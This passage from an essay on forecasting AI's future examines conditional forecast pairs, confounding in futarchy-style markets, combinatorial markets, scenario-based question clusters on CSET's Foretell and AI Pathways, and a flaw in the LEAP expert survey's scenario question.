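One exception is the extinction question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). Its forecast fell from 2% with 142 forecasters in October 2025 to 1% with 168 in the later listing. Forecasters can only receive a score if humans survive, so they score best by predicting as close to zero as possible. They may still answer honestly, but they have no scoring incentive to do so. The scheduled resolution date of January 2036 would be too early if general AI arrived after January 2031, but Metaculus treats such dates as estimates and can move them.

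### How many numbers does a forecaster need?

Five yes-or-no indicators and one outcome can turn out in 2⁶ = 64 ways. The 64 probabilities must add up to 100%, so a forecaster who gives 63 of them has described everything she believes about how the six events relate.

Linking each indicator only to the outcome takes far less work. The forecaster gives the probability of the outcome, then two numbers for each of the five indicators: the indicator's own probability and the probability of the outcome if the indicator happens. That makes 11 numbers (1 + 5 × 2). The probability of the outcome if an indicator does not happen follows from these by the law of total probability. Metaculus also collects this probability, so its version would take 16 entries, and the five extra ones can contradict the rest. For the four indicators in the Conditional Trees series, a forecaster makes 13 entries when nine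 would be enough. A complete description of those indicators and the outcome would take 31.

Using 11 numbers instead of 63 leaves out the 52 that would have described how the indicators overlap, which is where Arjun and Bernice differed. Suppose a forecaster gives the outcome a 10% chance and would go to 30% after seeing either of two indicators. If the indicators always happen together, seeing both still leaves her at 30%. If they are independent, both in cases where the outcome will happen and in cases where it won't, each multiplies the odds by about 3.9, and seeing both takes her to 62%. She would give the same answers to the two conditional pairs in either case.

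Asking about combinations of conditions creates a scoring problem, because a forecast counts only if its combination occurs. If three successive conditions each have a 30% chance once the earlier ones are met, all three are met only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. Someone who forecasts what happens after all three are met, in 37 unrelated chains of this kind, can expect to have one forecast scored. She could instead forecast the outcome for all eight combinations of the three conditions, so that one forecast is certain to count. But if the conditions are independent, there is a 34% chance that it will be the forecast for none of them happening, which is usually the case that interests people least.

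### Why a conditional forecast is not a policy's effect

Suppose the parent question in a pair is whether the United States will require licences for large AI training runs by 2028, and the child question is whether AI will cause a disaster that kills at least 1,000 people by 2032. Forecasters give the disaster a 7% chance if licences are required and a 3% chance if they are not. These answers do not necessarily mean that the forecasters expect licensing to make disasters more likely.

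They might believe the opposite. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance of an alarming AI incident in 2027, which would reveal a real danger and push Congress to act. Suppose they also think licensing would halve the risk of disaster whether or not there was an incident.

| | Incident (20%) | No incident (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Disaster with the law | 10% | 1% |
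| Disaster without the law | 20% | 2% |

The law would pass in 24% of cases, and two thirds of those would follow an incident. The risk when the law passes is therefore (0.16 × 10% + 0.08 × 1%) / 0.24 = 7%. Most cases without the law would also have no incident, so the risk there is only about 3%. Finding the effect of the law requires holding the chance of an incident at 20% in both calculations, which gives a risk of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8% with the law and 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6% without it.

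Statisticians write the first kind of probability as P(A | B), the chance of A after observing B, and the second as P(A | do(B)), the chance of A if someone brings B about. In its launch announcement, Metaculus recommends pairs where one event leads to the other and pairs where a third factor drives both. Both types of pair can be informative, but Metaculus also describes pairs as a step towards understanding the impact of policy decisions, and a third factor can make the answer badly misleading for that purpose.

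Bloggers and economists have argued about this for years because of futarchy, a system proposed by the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson. People bet on how well things will go under each of several policies, and the government adopts the one with the best price. Bets on the rejected policies are refunded. In 2015, Anders_H objected in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* that a common cause can distort the prices. His example was a market on whether electing Hillary Clinton would lead to a nuclear attack, where the danger actually depended on whether Kim Jong-un was still in power.

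The blogger Dynomight (2025) extended the objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, arguing that a decision can also reveal what the decision-maker knows or wants. Traders might think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk and still bet on a lower share price if he is fired, because his dismissal would suggest that the board's chair wanted to ruin him. Similarly, a government that suddenly halted AI training might well know about a danger that forecasters did not.

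Letting the market choose the policy doesn't solve the problem, as Dynomight shows with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The coin with the higher price gets flipped, a contract on it pays $1 for heads, and bets on the other coin are refunded. A is more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and its buyers will get their money back, and if they discover that it always lands heads, it will be flipped and pay $1. Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can make traders always bid what they believe, as long as bets are cancelled when the price is low. The payouts can't depend on what would have happened in the cancelled cases, so traders have no reason to reveal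 their beliefs about them.

Hanson replied that prices will settle on whichever version of the conditional probability wins the most bets, and that decision-makers should want that version. Dynomight asked what assumptions would make it the causal one. Hanson later called the problem minor in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. One of his remedies is to let insiders trade and make the time of the decision clear, so that the price already includes what the decision-makers know. A commenter on Dynomight's post argued that the market can still pick the best option even if it misprices unlikely ones, because traders have a reason to overpay for an option only while it looks unlikely to win. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts how a user named Bolton Bailey then set up the coin experiment as a real market.

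Dynomight has the stronger argument about what the prices mean. Hanson's remedy deals with secrets that insiders are willing to trade on, but it wouldn't help in the licensing example, where the law passes mainly in the more dangerous cases even if everyone hears about the incident. Deciding at random whether to pass the law would remove the link between danger and the law's passage, but no legislature is likely to agree to that.

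The coin problem hardly affects Metaculus, because its forecasts don't decide whether a condition is met. Common causes are still a problem for anyone choosing a policy, but much less so for someone trying to tell which route AI is taking. If the licensing law passes, an observer who knows nothing else should raise their estimate of the chance of disaster to 7%, because the law's passage is a sign that something has gone wrong. Dynomight likewise wants more conditional markets, provided people read them as they would observational statistics.

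Forecasters can get closer to a causal answer by adding the common cause as another condition. In the licensing example, one pair of questions would assume an incident and another would assume none. The forecasts would be 10% with the law and 20% without it if there is an incident, and 1% and 2% if there isn't, which shows that the law helps in both cases. This works only if the question writer thought of the incident in advance.

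### Markets that keep linked forecasts consistent

Hanson also designed a way to prevent the contradictions found on Metaculus. In a combinatorial market, an automated market maker keeps a single set of probabilities covering every combination of answers. Traders can bet on any question, or on one question given a particular answer to another, and the market maker updates every probability the bet affects.

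Anna gave automated AI research a 50% chance. She gave general AI a 70% chance if AI research is automated and a 10% chance if it isn't, which makes 40% overall. Suppose a trader moves the 70% to 80%. The chance that both events happen rises from 35% to 40%, and the chance of automated research without general AI falls from 15% to 10%. The other two combinations stay the same. The overall forecast for general AI therefore rises to 45%, although no one traded on it directly, and the forecast for automated research stays at 50%. If AI research is then automated, the market maker removes the two combinations in which it isn't, and the forecast for general AI rises to 80%.

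The trader gains or loses points according to the change in the logarithm of the probability, as with Metaculus' Baseline score. On the same scale, if research is automated, raising the probability from 70% to 80% earns 19 points if general AI arrives and loses 58 if it does not. If research is not automated, the trader neither gains nor loses. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) recommends this design in place of separate markets whose bets are called off.

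The market maker can lose money to well-informed traders, so someone has to subsidise it, but the cost grows slowly. On this scale, it can lose at most 100 points on one yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, and at most 1,000 points on ten such questions.

Storing the probabilities is harder, since the number of combinations doubles with each question. A Bayesian network, which records only the direct links between events, can reduce how many probabilities are needed. A network that links five indicators only to the outcome needs 11 numbers, the same as the pairs. It needs so few because it assumes that the indicators are independent once the outcome is known, which is often false for overlapping warnings about AI. Adding links between the indicators would fix this, but someone would have to forecast those links too.

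Hanson and colleagues at George Mason tried the design in two public projects funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. DAGGRE covered world events from 2011 to 2013, and its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology until 2015. The projects showed that software could run linked markets on many real questions at once, but neither survives as a public platform.

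Consistent forecasts can also be inaccurate. If 12 people are forecasting, a careless change to one link will spread to every connected question, and the result will look more authoritative than visibly inconsistent forecasts. Making a market consistent also doesn't make its conditional probabilities a measure of a policy's effect. In the licensing example, the market would still show 7% and 3%.

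AI forecasters could do the work that human volunteers have mostly left undone. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before his November 2026 essay and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought that AI forecasters were still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions. The institute is now testing whether the AI forecasters can tell conditional forecasts from causal ones in the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

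## Questions written from rival scenarios: Foretell and AI Pathways

A conditional pair links only two events, but governments often have to prepare for futures in which trade, defence spending and the technology industry all change together. Planners describe these futures in written scenarios. In 2020, forecasting researchers began writing questions based on several rival scenarios, hoping the answers would give early signs of which one was emerging.

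*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that scenario planning and forecasting have opposite weaknesses. Scenario planners imagine very different futures but don't say which is likely. A RAND study of Chinese strategy, for example, ended with four possible Chinas in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. No government can prepare fully for all four. Forecasters can estimate the chance that a skirmish in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by the end of the year, but nobody can word a precise question about how far China will threaten American interests in the coming decades.

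Their remedy is a question cluster, a set of short-term, resolvable questions that together point towards or away from a scenario. For the scenario of a triumphant China, they suggest asking whether China will control the Taiwan-held island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether China's economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its international television network will have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America. If all the forecasts moved in the same direction, the United States might want to rethink its strategy, though no single answer would settle the argument. Intelligence agencies have long watched for warning signs such as large troop movements, but forecasts can give earlier warning because they can change before anything has happened.

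### From a scenario to a trend

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a simplified version of this idea on Foretell, a public forecasting platform it launched in 2020. By October, Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students in relevant fields. Aiken and Page (2020), in *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, describe the scenarios behind its first questions:

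- In "Domestic & Securitized", the economy stays weak and tensions between the US and China rise. Private money for speculative AI projects dries up, and defence funding replaces some of it.
- In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease and the AI industry booms. Technology companies hire remote workers all over the world.
- In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", the AI industry booms while tensions rise. Companies that want foreign workers and customers clash with a government worried about security.

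In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) explain how to turn these scenarios into measurable quantities. They break each scenario down into predictors, which are trends that should appear early if that scenario is unfolding, and then choose metrics for each predictor. For example, one predictor is rising tension between the US and China. Nobody can observe tension directly, so they use metrics such as the value of trade between the two countries.

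Forecasters see the past values of each metric and predict the next ones. Separately, a statistical model extends the historical data to produce a projection. The difference between the two is the trend departure, which Page and colleagues divide by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval so that they can compare steady metrics with volatile ones:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) / width of the confidence interval

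For trade in 2021, the crowd forecast $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 0.9 interval widths toward less trade. The actual shortfall in 2019 was smaller, at $109 billion, but more surprising, at 1.5 interval widths, because trade had been steadier until then and the interval was only $71 billion wide.

The departures for the other three tension metrics were 1.1 for a fall in Chinese nationals' share of O visas (for people of extraordinary ability), 0.5 for unfavourable American opinion of China, and 0 for Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. The average of all four metrics, including trade, is 0.6. Weighting trade at 50%, airspace at 10% and the other two at 20% each would give 0.8, but Page and colleagues offer those weights only as an example and use the simple average.

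The table shows the crowd's expected departure for each predictor and the direction each scenario requires.

| Predictor | Trend departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | +0.6 | Up | Down | Up |
| Defense Department spending on AI research | +0.2 | Up | Down | Up |
| Commercial investment in AI research | +0.2 | Down | Up | Up |
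| Migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | Down | Up | – |
| Remote work in technology | +5.2 | Flat or down | Up | – |

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. They did not combine the predictors into an index for each scenario, because they thought an index based on so few metrics would magnify errors without adding insight.

Averaging the departures for each scenario, and counting those in the wrong direction as negative, would give Virtually Integrated a score of +0.9, Tense Balance +0.3 and Domestic & Securitized −0.9. Virtually Integrated, which Page and colleagues thought least likely, would come first only because the pandemic had pushed remote work far above its old trend. Without remote work, the scores would be −0.2, +0.3 and +0.2 respectively, which matches their conclusion.

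Trend departure can also miss a scenario that is already under way. If big technology companies' revenue has been growing fast and the crowd expects that to continue, the departure is zero, even though continued fast growth would be a sign of a boom.

### Letting experts choose what matters

CSET's researchers chose the first predictors themselves. For a later case study in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, Page (2021) instead consulted 17 experts from government, industry and universities about whether the relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley would improve over the next five years. In interviews, he asked experts to imagine that the relationship had gone better or worse than they expected and to give the most likely reasons.

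Their answers led to six factors, including Chinese military aggression, protests by technology workers and the strength of the American technology industry. Page added two measures of the relationship itself, contracts and access to skilled people, and found 19 metrics for the eight items. The experts judged how each factor would affect the relationship. They also forecast the metrics, as did 382 people on Foretell.

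This separates experts' disagreements about whether something will happen from their disagreements about what it would mean if it did. Anna and Ben had both kinds. Ten of the 17 expected the relationship to improve, and seven expected it to stay the same or get worse. The two groups' forecasts had statistically significant differences on three metrics.

| Metric | Experts expecting improvement | Other experts | Crowd |
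|---|---|---|---|
| Annual defence contracts with five big technology companies, mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Annual revenue of the same companies, mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |

The crowd sided with the less optimistic experts each time. But with 19 metrics, about one difference would reach the 5% significance level by chance. The two groups of experts were also small and may not represent anyone else.

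The revenue forecast couldn't settle much anyway, because the experts disagreed about what a stronger technology industry would do. About four of the ten optimists thought it would improve relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, and none of the other seven did. Most of the experts (82%) agreed that more Chinese aggression would bring the two closer. But the optimists gave China a lower chance of seizing a Taiwanese-held feature in the South China Sea than the others did (13% against 21%), so their optimism must have come from something else.

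Page acknowledges that some factors the experts thought critical, such as AI regulation and the Defense Department's culture, were hard to measure. Leaving them out may have made the relationship look more dependent on trade figures and opinion polls than the experts believed it was.

### What became of Foretell

The crowd forecast the metrics quite well. CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* covers the first 16 metrics to resolve. The crowd's average error was 0.34 on the trend-departure scale, compared with about 0.55 for the projections. The crowd did better on eight metrics, the projections did better on three, and they roughly tied on five. For trade in 2020, the crowd's forecast was $510 billion, the projection was $635 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. The sample was small, and some questions stayed open during the period they covered,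 so forecasters might have seen part of the answer.

The crowd expected the Defense Department's spending on AI contracts and grants to be well above the projection, but it was below. This mistake affected the scenarios directly because higher spending was one of the three predictors that had counted against Virtually Integrated.

The world of 2025 broadly looked most like the Tense Balance scenario, with a booming AI industry and poor relations between the US and China. This is only one outcome, and CSET didn't assign probabilities to the scenarios, so nobody can score its judgement of them.

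Foretell later moved to the University of Maryland under the name INFER. RAND and Cultivate Labs, the company that built the platform, took it over in 2024, and it became the RAND Forecasting Initiative that September. In May 2025, RAND aimed to make it the world's leading crowd forecasting project on policy questions (RAND, 2025). RAND has since closed it and left a read-only archive. Over seven seasons, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts, and the platform scored 298 of its 409 questions.

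Page and colleagues had hoped that continuous forecasts on dozens of metrics would work as a warning system. Such a system is useful only while someone maintains it, and the platform is no longer running, but work on the wider idea has continued. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as an addition to the scenario planning that intelligence analysts already do.

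### Does a question separate two scenarios?

Scoblic and Tetlock want each question in a cluster to have diagnostic value. A simple way to check this is to ask how likely a yes would be in each scenario. For scenarios A and B, Bayes' rule gives

odds of A to B after a yes = odds before × P(yes | A) / P(yes | B)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone thinks A and B are equally likely. If an event has an 80% chance in A and a 20% chance in B, the ratio is 4. The odds then move from 50:50 to 80:20 if the event happens, and to 20:80 if it doesn't. If the chances are 90% and 80%, the event happening moves the odds only to 53:47.

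A no to the 90% and 80% question would be more informative than a yes, moving the odds to 33:67, but it has only a 15% chance of happening. The 80% and 20% question has about 19 times the value of information.

Questions about unlikely events have the same weakness in reverse, because the likely answer is no and a no barely changes the odds. Scoblic and Tetlock's question about 10% growth might have had a 5% chance of a yes with a triumphant China and a 1% chance otherwise. Starting from even odds, a yes would have moved them to 83:17 in favor of a triumphant China, but a no would have moved them only to 49:51. China's official growth rate for 2023 was about 5%, so the question would have given little evidence about which scenario was unfolding.

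The next table applies the test to five subjects Foretell asked about, with the questions reworded to have yes-or-no answers. CSET recorded only the direction each scenario predicted, so all the probabilities here are illustrative. The last two columns show what even odds would become after a yes answer.

| Event | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Balance | Domestic : Tense | Virtual : Tense |
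|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China trade is below its projection | 85% | 20% | 80% | 52:48 | 20:80 |
| Defense Department AI contracts are above theirs | 80% | 30% | 75% | 52:48 | 29:71 |
| Big technology companies' revenue is above its projection | 40% | 80% | 75% | 35:65 | 52:48 |
| Private technology companies raise more than projected | 15% | 80% | 75% | 17:83 | 52:48 |
| The share of software jobs allowing remote work is above its projection | 80% | 95% | 85% | 48:52 | 53:47 |

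The trade and defence questions can help rule out Virtually Integrated, but they can't tell the other two scenarios apart. Distinguishing those two takes a question about the health of the industry, and fundraising works better than big companies' revenue because the largest firms survive the downturn in Domestic & Securitized. The remote-work metric had by far the largest departure from trend, but the question about it does almost nothing to distinguish the scenarios, since the pandemic would have sent people home in any of them.

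A forecaster can also use the ratios to combine answers. Trade in 2020 was below its projection, which would move even odds between Virtually Integrated and the Tense Balance to 20:80. Defence spending on AI was also below its projection. In the table, that outcome has a 70% chance in Virtually Integrated and a 25% chance in the Tense Balance, so it would bring the odds back to 41:59.

Multiplying the ratios assumes the answers are independent within each scenario, but related indicators often overlap, as they did in the conditional trees study. This is why Scoblic and Tetlock want a cluster to be diverse, and they compare it to a portfolio of investments that don't all rise and fall together.

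A later set of Foretell scenarios was easier to tell apart. In December 2020, CSET described four futures for the semiconductor trade using two predictors: whether China could still buy foreign chips, and whether it could still buy foreign machines for making them. New export controls on the machines would point directly to two of the four futures. Some of the seven metrics were still ambiguous. China's chip imports would fall if the United States and its allies blocked sales, but also, more slowly, if China bought the machines and learned to make its own chips.

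### Four futures in a two-day workshop

In 2023, shortly after organising an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development, the Future of Life Institute worked with Metaculus on AI Pathways, a project that used scenarios to look for policies that would reduce the risk from misaligned AI. It brought together about 20 people, including AI and policy experts and forecasters from Metaculus's professional team.

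The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 based on two uncertainties. The first combined how fast AI would advance once it became very capable with whether one developer or many would lead. The second was whether laboratories and countries would cooperate or compete. The experts then listed developments that would make each scenario more likely and ranked them. For the top 20 or so developments, the group identified relevant government policies and agreements between laboratories, and turned them into forecasting questions.

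Questions received five or six forecasts on average, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the medians as authoritative. The forecast chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on policies for AI hardware. If those were the probabilities in two scenarios, a yes would move even odds between them only to 43:57. With so few forecasters, one or two different participants could have closed or doubled the gap between the two forecasts.

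The definitions would also have made some questions hard to use. An organisation counted as at the forefront if it had trained a model with at least a tenth of the computing power used to train the first transformative AI, roughly AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody could apply that test until people agreed which system was first. A "moderate catastrophe" was any disaster that led a senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Officials do that often, so a yes might not indicate a serious disaster.

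One of the four scenarios, "Pause Perdures", describes a lasting halt to the largest training runs. In the story its working group wrote to show how this could happen, OpenAI releases GPT-5 in mid-2025. The next year, terrorists use a model of that level to blackmail politicians in several countries with a mix of real and fabricated material. The scandal leads to resignations, suicides and an assassination, and then to a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. China, at least five years behind throughout, accepts the treaty in return for access to the AI chip supply chain.

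OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but that is almost no evidence for or against a pause, because the release would have been about as likely in any of the four scenarios. The state of Chinese AI is more informative. This version of the story depended on a five-year gap between American and Chinese AI, which no longer exists. By late 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the American leaders. A lasting pause could still come about in another way, as the group recognised when it suggested an alternative to the treaty.

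### Tool AI and d/acc

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, gave the same name to a separate project in 2025. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two scenarios for 2035 after interviewing experts, and the institute worked with Metaculus on a tournament of questions about milestones in each scenario.

In the Tool AI scenario, people get many of the benefits they hope for from general AI without building it. They instead develop powerful systems with limited agency, often narrow in scope, that assist people and leave the decisions to them. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, defines tools more exactly, using three properties: autonomy, generality and capability. A system counts as a tool if it lacks enough of these that people can still control it. For example, an auction-bidding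 bot is autonomous but narrow and not very capable, and a small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable.

The d/acc scenario takes its name from an idea of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, expands the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The idea is to speed up technology in general, but put most effort into technologies that are better for defence than for attack. In Foresight's version, many groups coordinate from the bottom up, using systems that protect privacy and withstand shocks, and no single company or government controls the result.

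The Foresight Institute offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments on the tournament's questions, regardless of how accurate their forecasts were. Rewarding comments makes sense when questions may take years to resolve, and written reasons can show why a forecaster expects one route over another. But a judge then has to decide whose reasoning is best, which is the problem pathway questions were meant to solve. According to Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, the prize ended in November 2025, while the questions stay open until 2030. After the prize ended, the only incentive to keep forecasts up to date was Metaculus's ordinary scoring.

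These scenarios are harder to separate with questions than Foretell's were, because they are not opposites. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Erkers discusses how people could combine them and presents both as alternatives to the default race towards general AI. A useful set of questions must therefore also distinguish each scenario from that race. Three invented questions, again with illustrative probabilities, show how different the two tasks are.

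| Event by 2030 | Tool AI | d/acc | Race | Tool AI : d/acc | Tool AI : race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators approve a drug that AI designed | 80% | 75% | 80% | 52:48 | 50:50 |
| A major power limits by law how autonomous the most capable AI may be | 60% | 25% | 5% | 71:29 | 92:8 |
| Anyone can download a model about as capable as the best private one | 30% | 70% | 35% | 30:70 | 46:54 |

The drug is a natural milestone for the Tool AI scenario, but a yes to that question would not be evidence for the scenario. The question about the downloadable model distinguishes Tool AI from d/acc quite well, but it gives almost no evidence about whether the world is following Tool AI or racing towards general AI. Only the question about the legal limit helps distinguish Tool AI from both d/acc and the race to general AI.

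### When none of the scenarios is right

The likelihood ratio compares two scenarios, so it can't be used to tell whether both are wrong. An event with an 8% chance in scenario A and a 2% chance in scenario B moves even odds to 80:20 in favor of A, and so does an event with chances of 80% and 20%. But the first event was unlikely in both scenarios.

Adding a category for all other futures shows the problem. Suppose a forecaster gives A and B 40% each and leaves 20% for other futures, in which the event has a 50% chance. Once the event happens, A falls to 23%, B falls to 6%, and the other futures rise to 71%. But it is hard to estimate how likely an event would be in a future nobody has described.

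Foretell's designers knowingly left out one future, in which tensions and the AI industry both decline. Aiken and Page thought its most likely cause was an "AI winter", a collapse of interest in AI that would make the technology less important to security policy. Page and colleagues later added that experts they had consulted thought it unlikely. The omission did no harm, because the industry boomed. Foresight's pair of scenarios leaves out the race, and that omission matters more. By late 2026, the leading AI systems were working as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That looks more like the race than like tools with limited agency. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* defends the scenarios as starting points for criticism rather than predictions. This is a fair answer to the complaint that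 they are unlikely, but it also means that their milestones cover only part of what might happen.

Detailed stories can also seem more likely than they are, as in the conjunction fallacy. Scoblic and Tetlock argue that question clusters protect against this, because precise questions keep people from reinterpreting events and the best ones can disprove a scenario. That works only if someone picks such questions, and a writer who finds a story convincing will tend to choose events it makes likely without checking whether rival stories make them just as likely. It would help to have people who prefer a rival scenario estimate the probabilities. Collecting forecasts conditional on each scenario, as some later surveys have done, would also help.

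Hopes are harder to separate from expectations. The Foresight Institute describes its futures as both "desirable" and "realistic", and asks readers which they most want to help bring about. The 2023 workshop also mixed the two, since it was looking for ways to steer towards a good future and one of its partners was campaigning for a pause. People can forecast honestly a future they want, but if all the milestones come from futures their writers like, a string of missed ones shows only that the world is going somewhere else, not where it is going.

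Page and colleagues raised a related worry, that forecasters might distort their answers to promote a policy. They thought the risk was too small to outweigh the benefits, and preferred to deal with such cases as they arose. That was reasonable on Foretell, where many questions resolved within a year or so, because anyone who exaggerated would soon have a poor score. But on a question that stays open until 2030, an advocate can influence the forecast for years before their score suffers.

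## Slow, moderate or rapid progress: two expert surveys built on scenarios

Unlike CSET, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to estimate how likely each of its scenarios was. It described three scenarios in the first survey of its expert panel, LEAP, in the summer of 2025. A team with some of the same members then used those scenarios in a survey about the American economy, and asked respondents what would happen to growth and jobs in each.

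### Three versions of 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it. A capability counts if some AI system has it, costs no more to run than a professional's 2025 salary for the same time, and is about as reliable as a professional. Each description has several paragraphs of examples, some of which appear in the table.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
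| Research | AI reviews literature as well as a good PhD student, but people make nearly all the breakthroughs | Automated labs with human assistants make fast, incremental advances | AI researchers do years of work in months, weeks or days |
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take an expert 8 hours | AI can do almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can beat AI |
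| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Need only a publisher's normal editing | Could win a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Driving | No car can go everywhere a human driver can | Robotaxis can | Robotaxis can, even off-road, and are 99.9% safer than people |
| Housework | Robots load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Robots do it in any American home, as fast as most people | Robots do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

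Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in a later vote, not which scenario they expected themselves. The institute will hold that vote in December 2030, asking the panel which scenario best matches the progress AI has made, and the vote shares will settle the question. If LEAP no longer exists, the institute will recruit a panel with a similar mix of fields.

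The question text gave the share of computer scientists on the panel as 40%, but according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, it had fallen to 22% by the time recruitment finished. The change probably matters little, since experts from different fields gave similar forecasts on most questions.

### Why let a panel decide?

LEAP uses outside data where it can. Its question on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, depends on scores published by the research group Epoch AI. But no organisation publishes data on whether the world is in the moderate scenario. If an administrator required every item in the scenario's description to come true, a world that lacked only the dishwashing robots would not qualify. A panel can instead judge how well the world fits the description overall.

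The institute could also have left the question unscored, but LEAP is partly meant to find out which experts forecast well, and that requires scoring their answers. The institute did leave unscored its question about AI's place on Nate Silver's scale of important technologies, which it called "inherently subjective". It offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful reasons instead.

Ezra Karger, who works on LEAP, gave another reason. Suppose a panelist called Bob will say in 2030 that progress was rapid, whatever happens. His verdict would be worthless, but he may still predict his colleagues' votes well, and the institute can reward him for doing so.

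A forecast of the vote is hard to interpret because it combines a belief about AI with a belief about the voters. Someone who predicts a 50% share for "rapid" may think that rapid progress has a 50% chance of happening and that everyone will recognise it if it does. Someone else may predict the same share because they expect ordinary progress that half the panel will call rapid.

### When 23% is not a probability

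In the institute's first results, published on 10 November 2025, the average expert predicted that 23% of the vote would go to the rapid scenario, 28% to the slow one and 49% to the moderate one. The institute reported the first two figures as the chances that the average expert gave those scenarios.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election. Someone who forecasts that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote might put his chance of winning at 70% or 90%, not 55%. She also imagined asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree with each other, so someone who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not might answer 100%, and someone who thinks it is slightly less likely than not might answer 0%.

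A blogger took up the argument in December. In titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), an imaginary panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid and 20% likely to choose it otherwise. Applying the same percentages to individual votes gives an expected share of

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

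This panelist could reasonably have entered her probability of rapid progress (23%), the average share she expects (36%) or the share she considers most likely (20%). LEAP scores estimates of this kind by squared error, so her best answer is 36%, but few people work that out while taking a survey.

Working backwards from a predicted share is even harder. The table shows what a predicted share of 23% would imply about rapid progress, depending on how the forecaster expects the panel to vote.

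| Votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Votes for "rapid" if it is not | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |
| 23% | 23% | Any |

The institute's original wording was right only for forecasters like the one in the first row, who expect the panel to be unanimous and correct.

Some panelists probably never made the calculation, because they misread the question. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. The report describes the question in two ways, neither accurate. A separate question about AI in schools had to be discarded because forecasters had read it in opposing ways. The 23% is therefore probably an average of predicted vote shares and ordinary probabilities, and nobody can now separate them.

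By 2 December, the institute had corrected its report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Some press coverage had already made stronger claims than either version of the report. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that most of the experts disagreed that AI would reach superintelligence by the end of the decade. The closest thing to evidence for that claim was the scenario question, in which the experts predicted how other people would vote.

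Karger replied that the mistake had no large effect on the report's findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. That is fair, and titotal agreed that one faulty question out of 18 does not discredit the rest. But the faulty question came closest to what most readers wanted to know.

The blogger suggests asking two or three questions instead of one. Panelists would first give their own probability for each scenario, which would show what they actually believe but couldn't be scored. They would then give the chance that each scenario gets the most votes, or the share of the panel they expect to agree with them if progress is rapid, either of which can be scored.

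### Was the slow scenario slow enough?

Panelists had to divide the vote between three scenarios, and Bouchard originally objected that even the slow one described general AI or something close to it. That scenario includes software that can do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, an assistant as good as a competent person at any well-defined task of up to an hour, and robots that load dishwashers. She put the chance of all this by 2030 at well below 0.1%.

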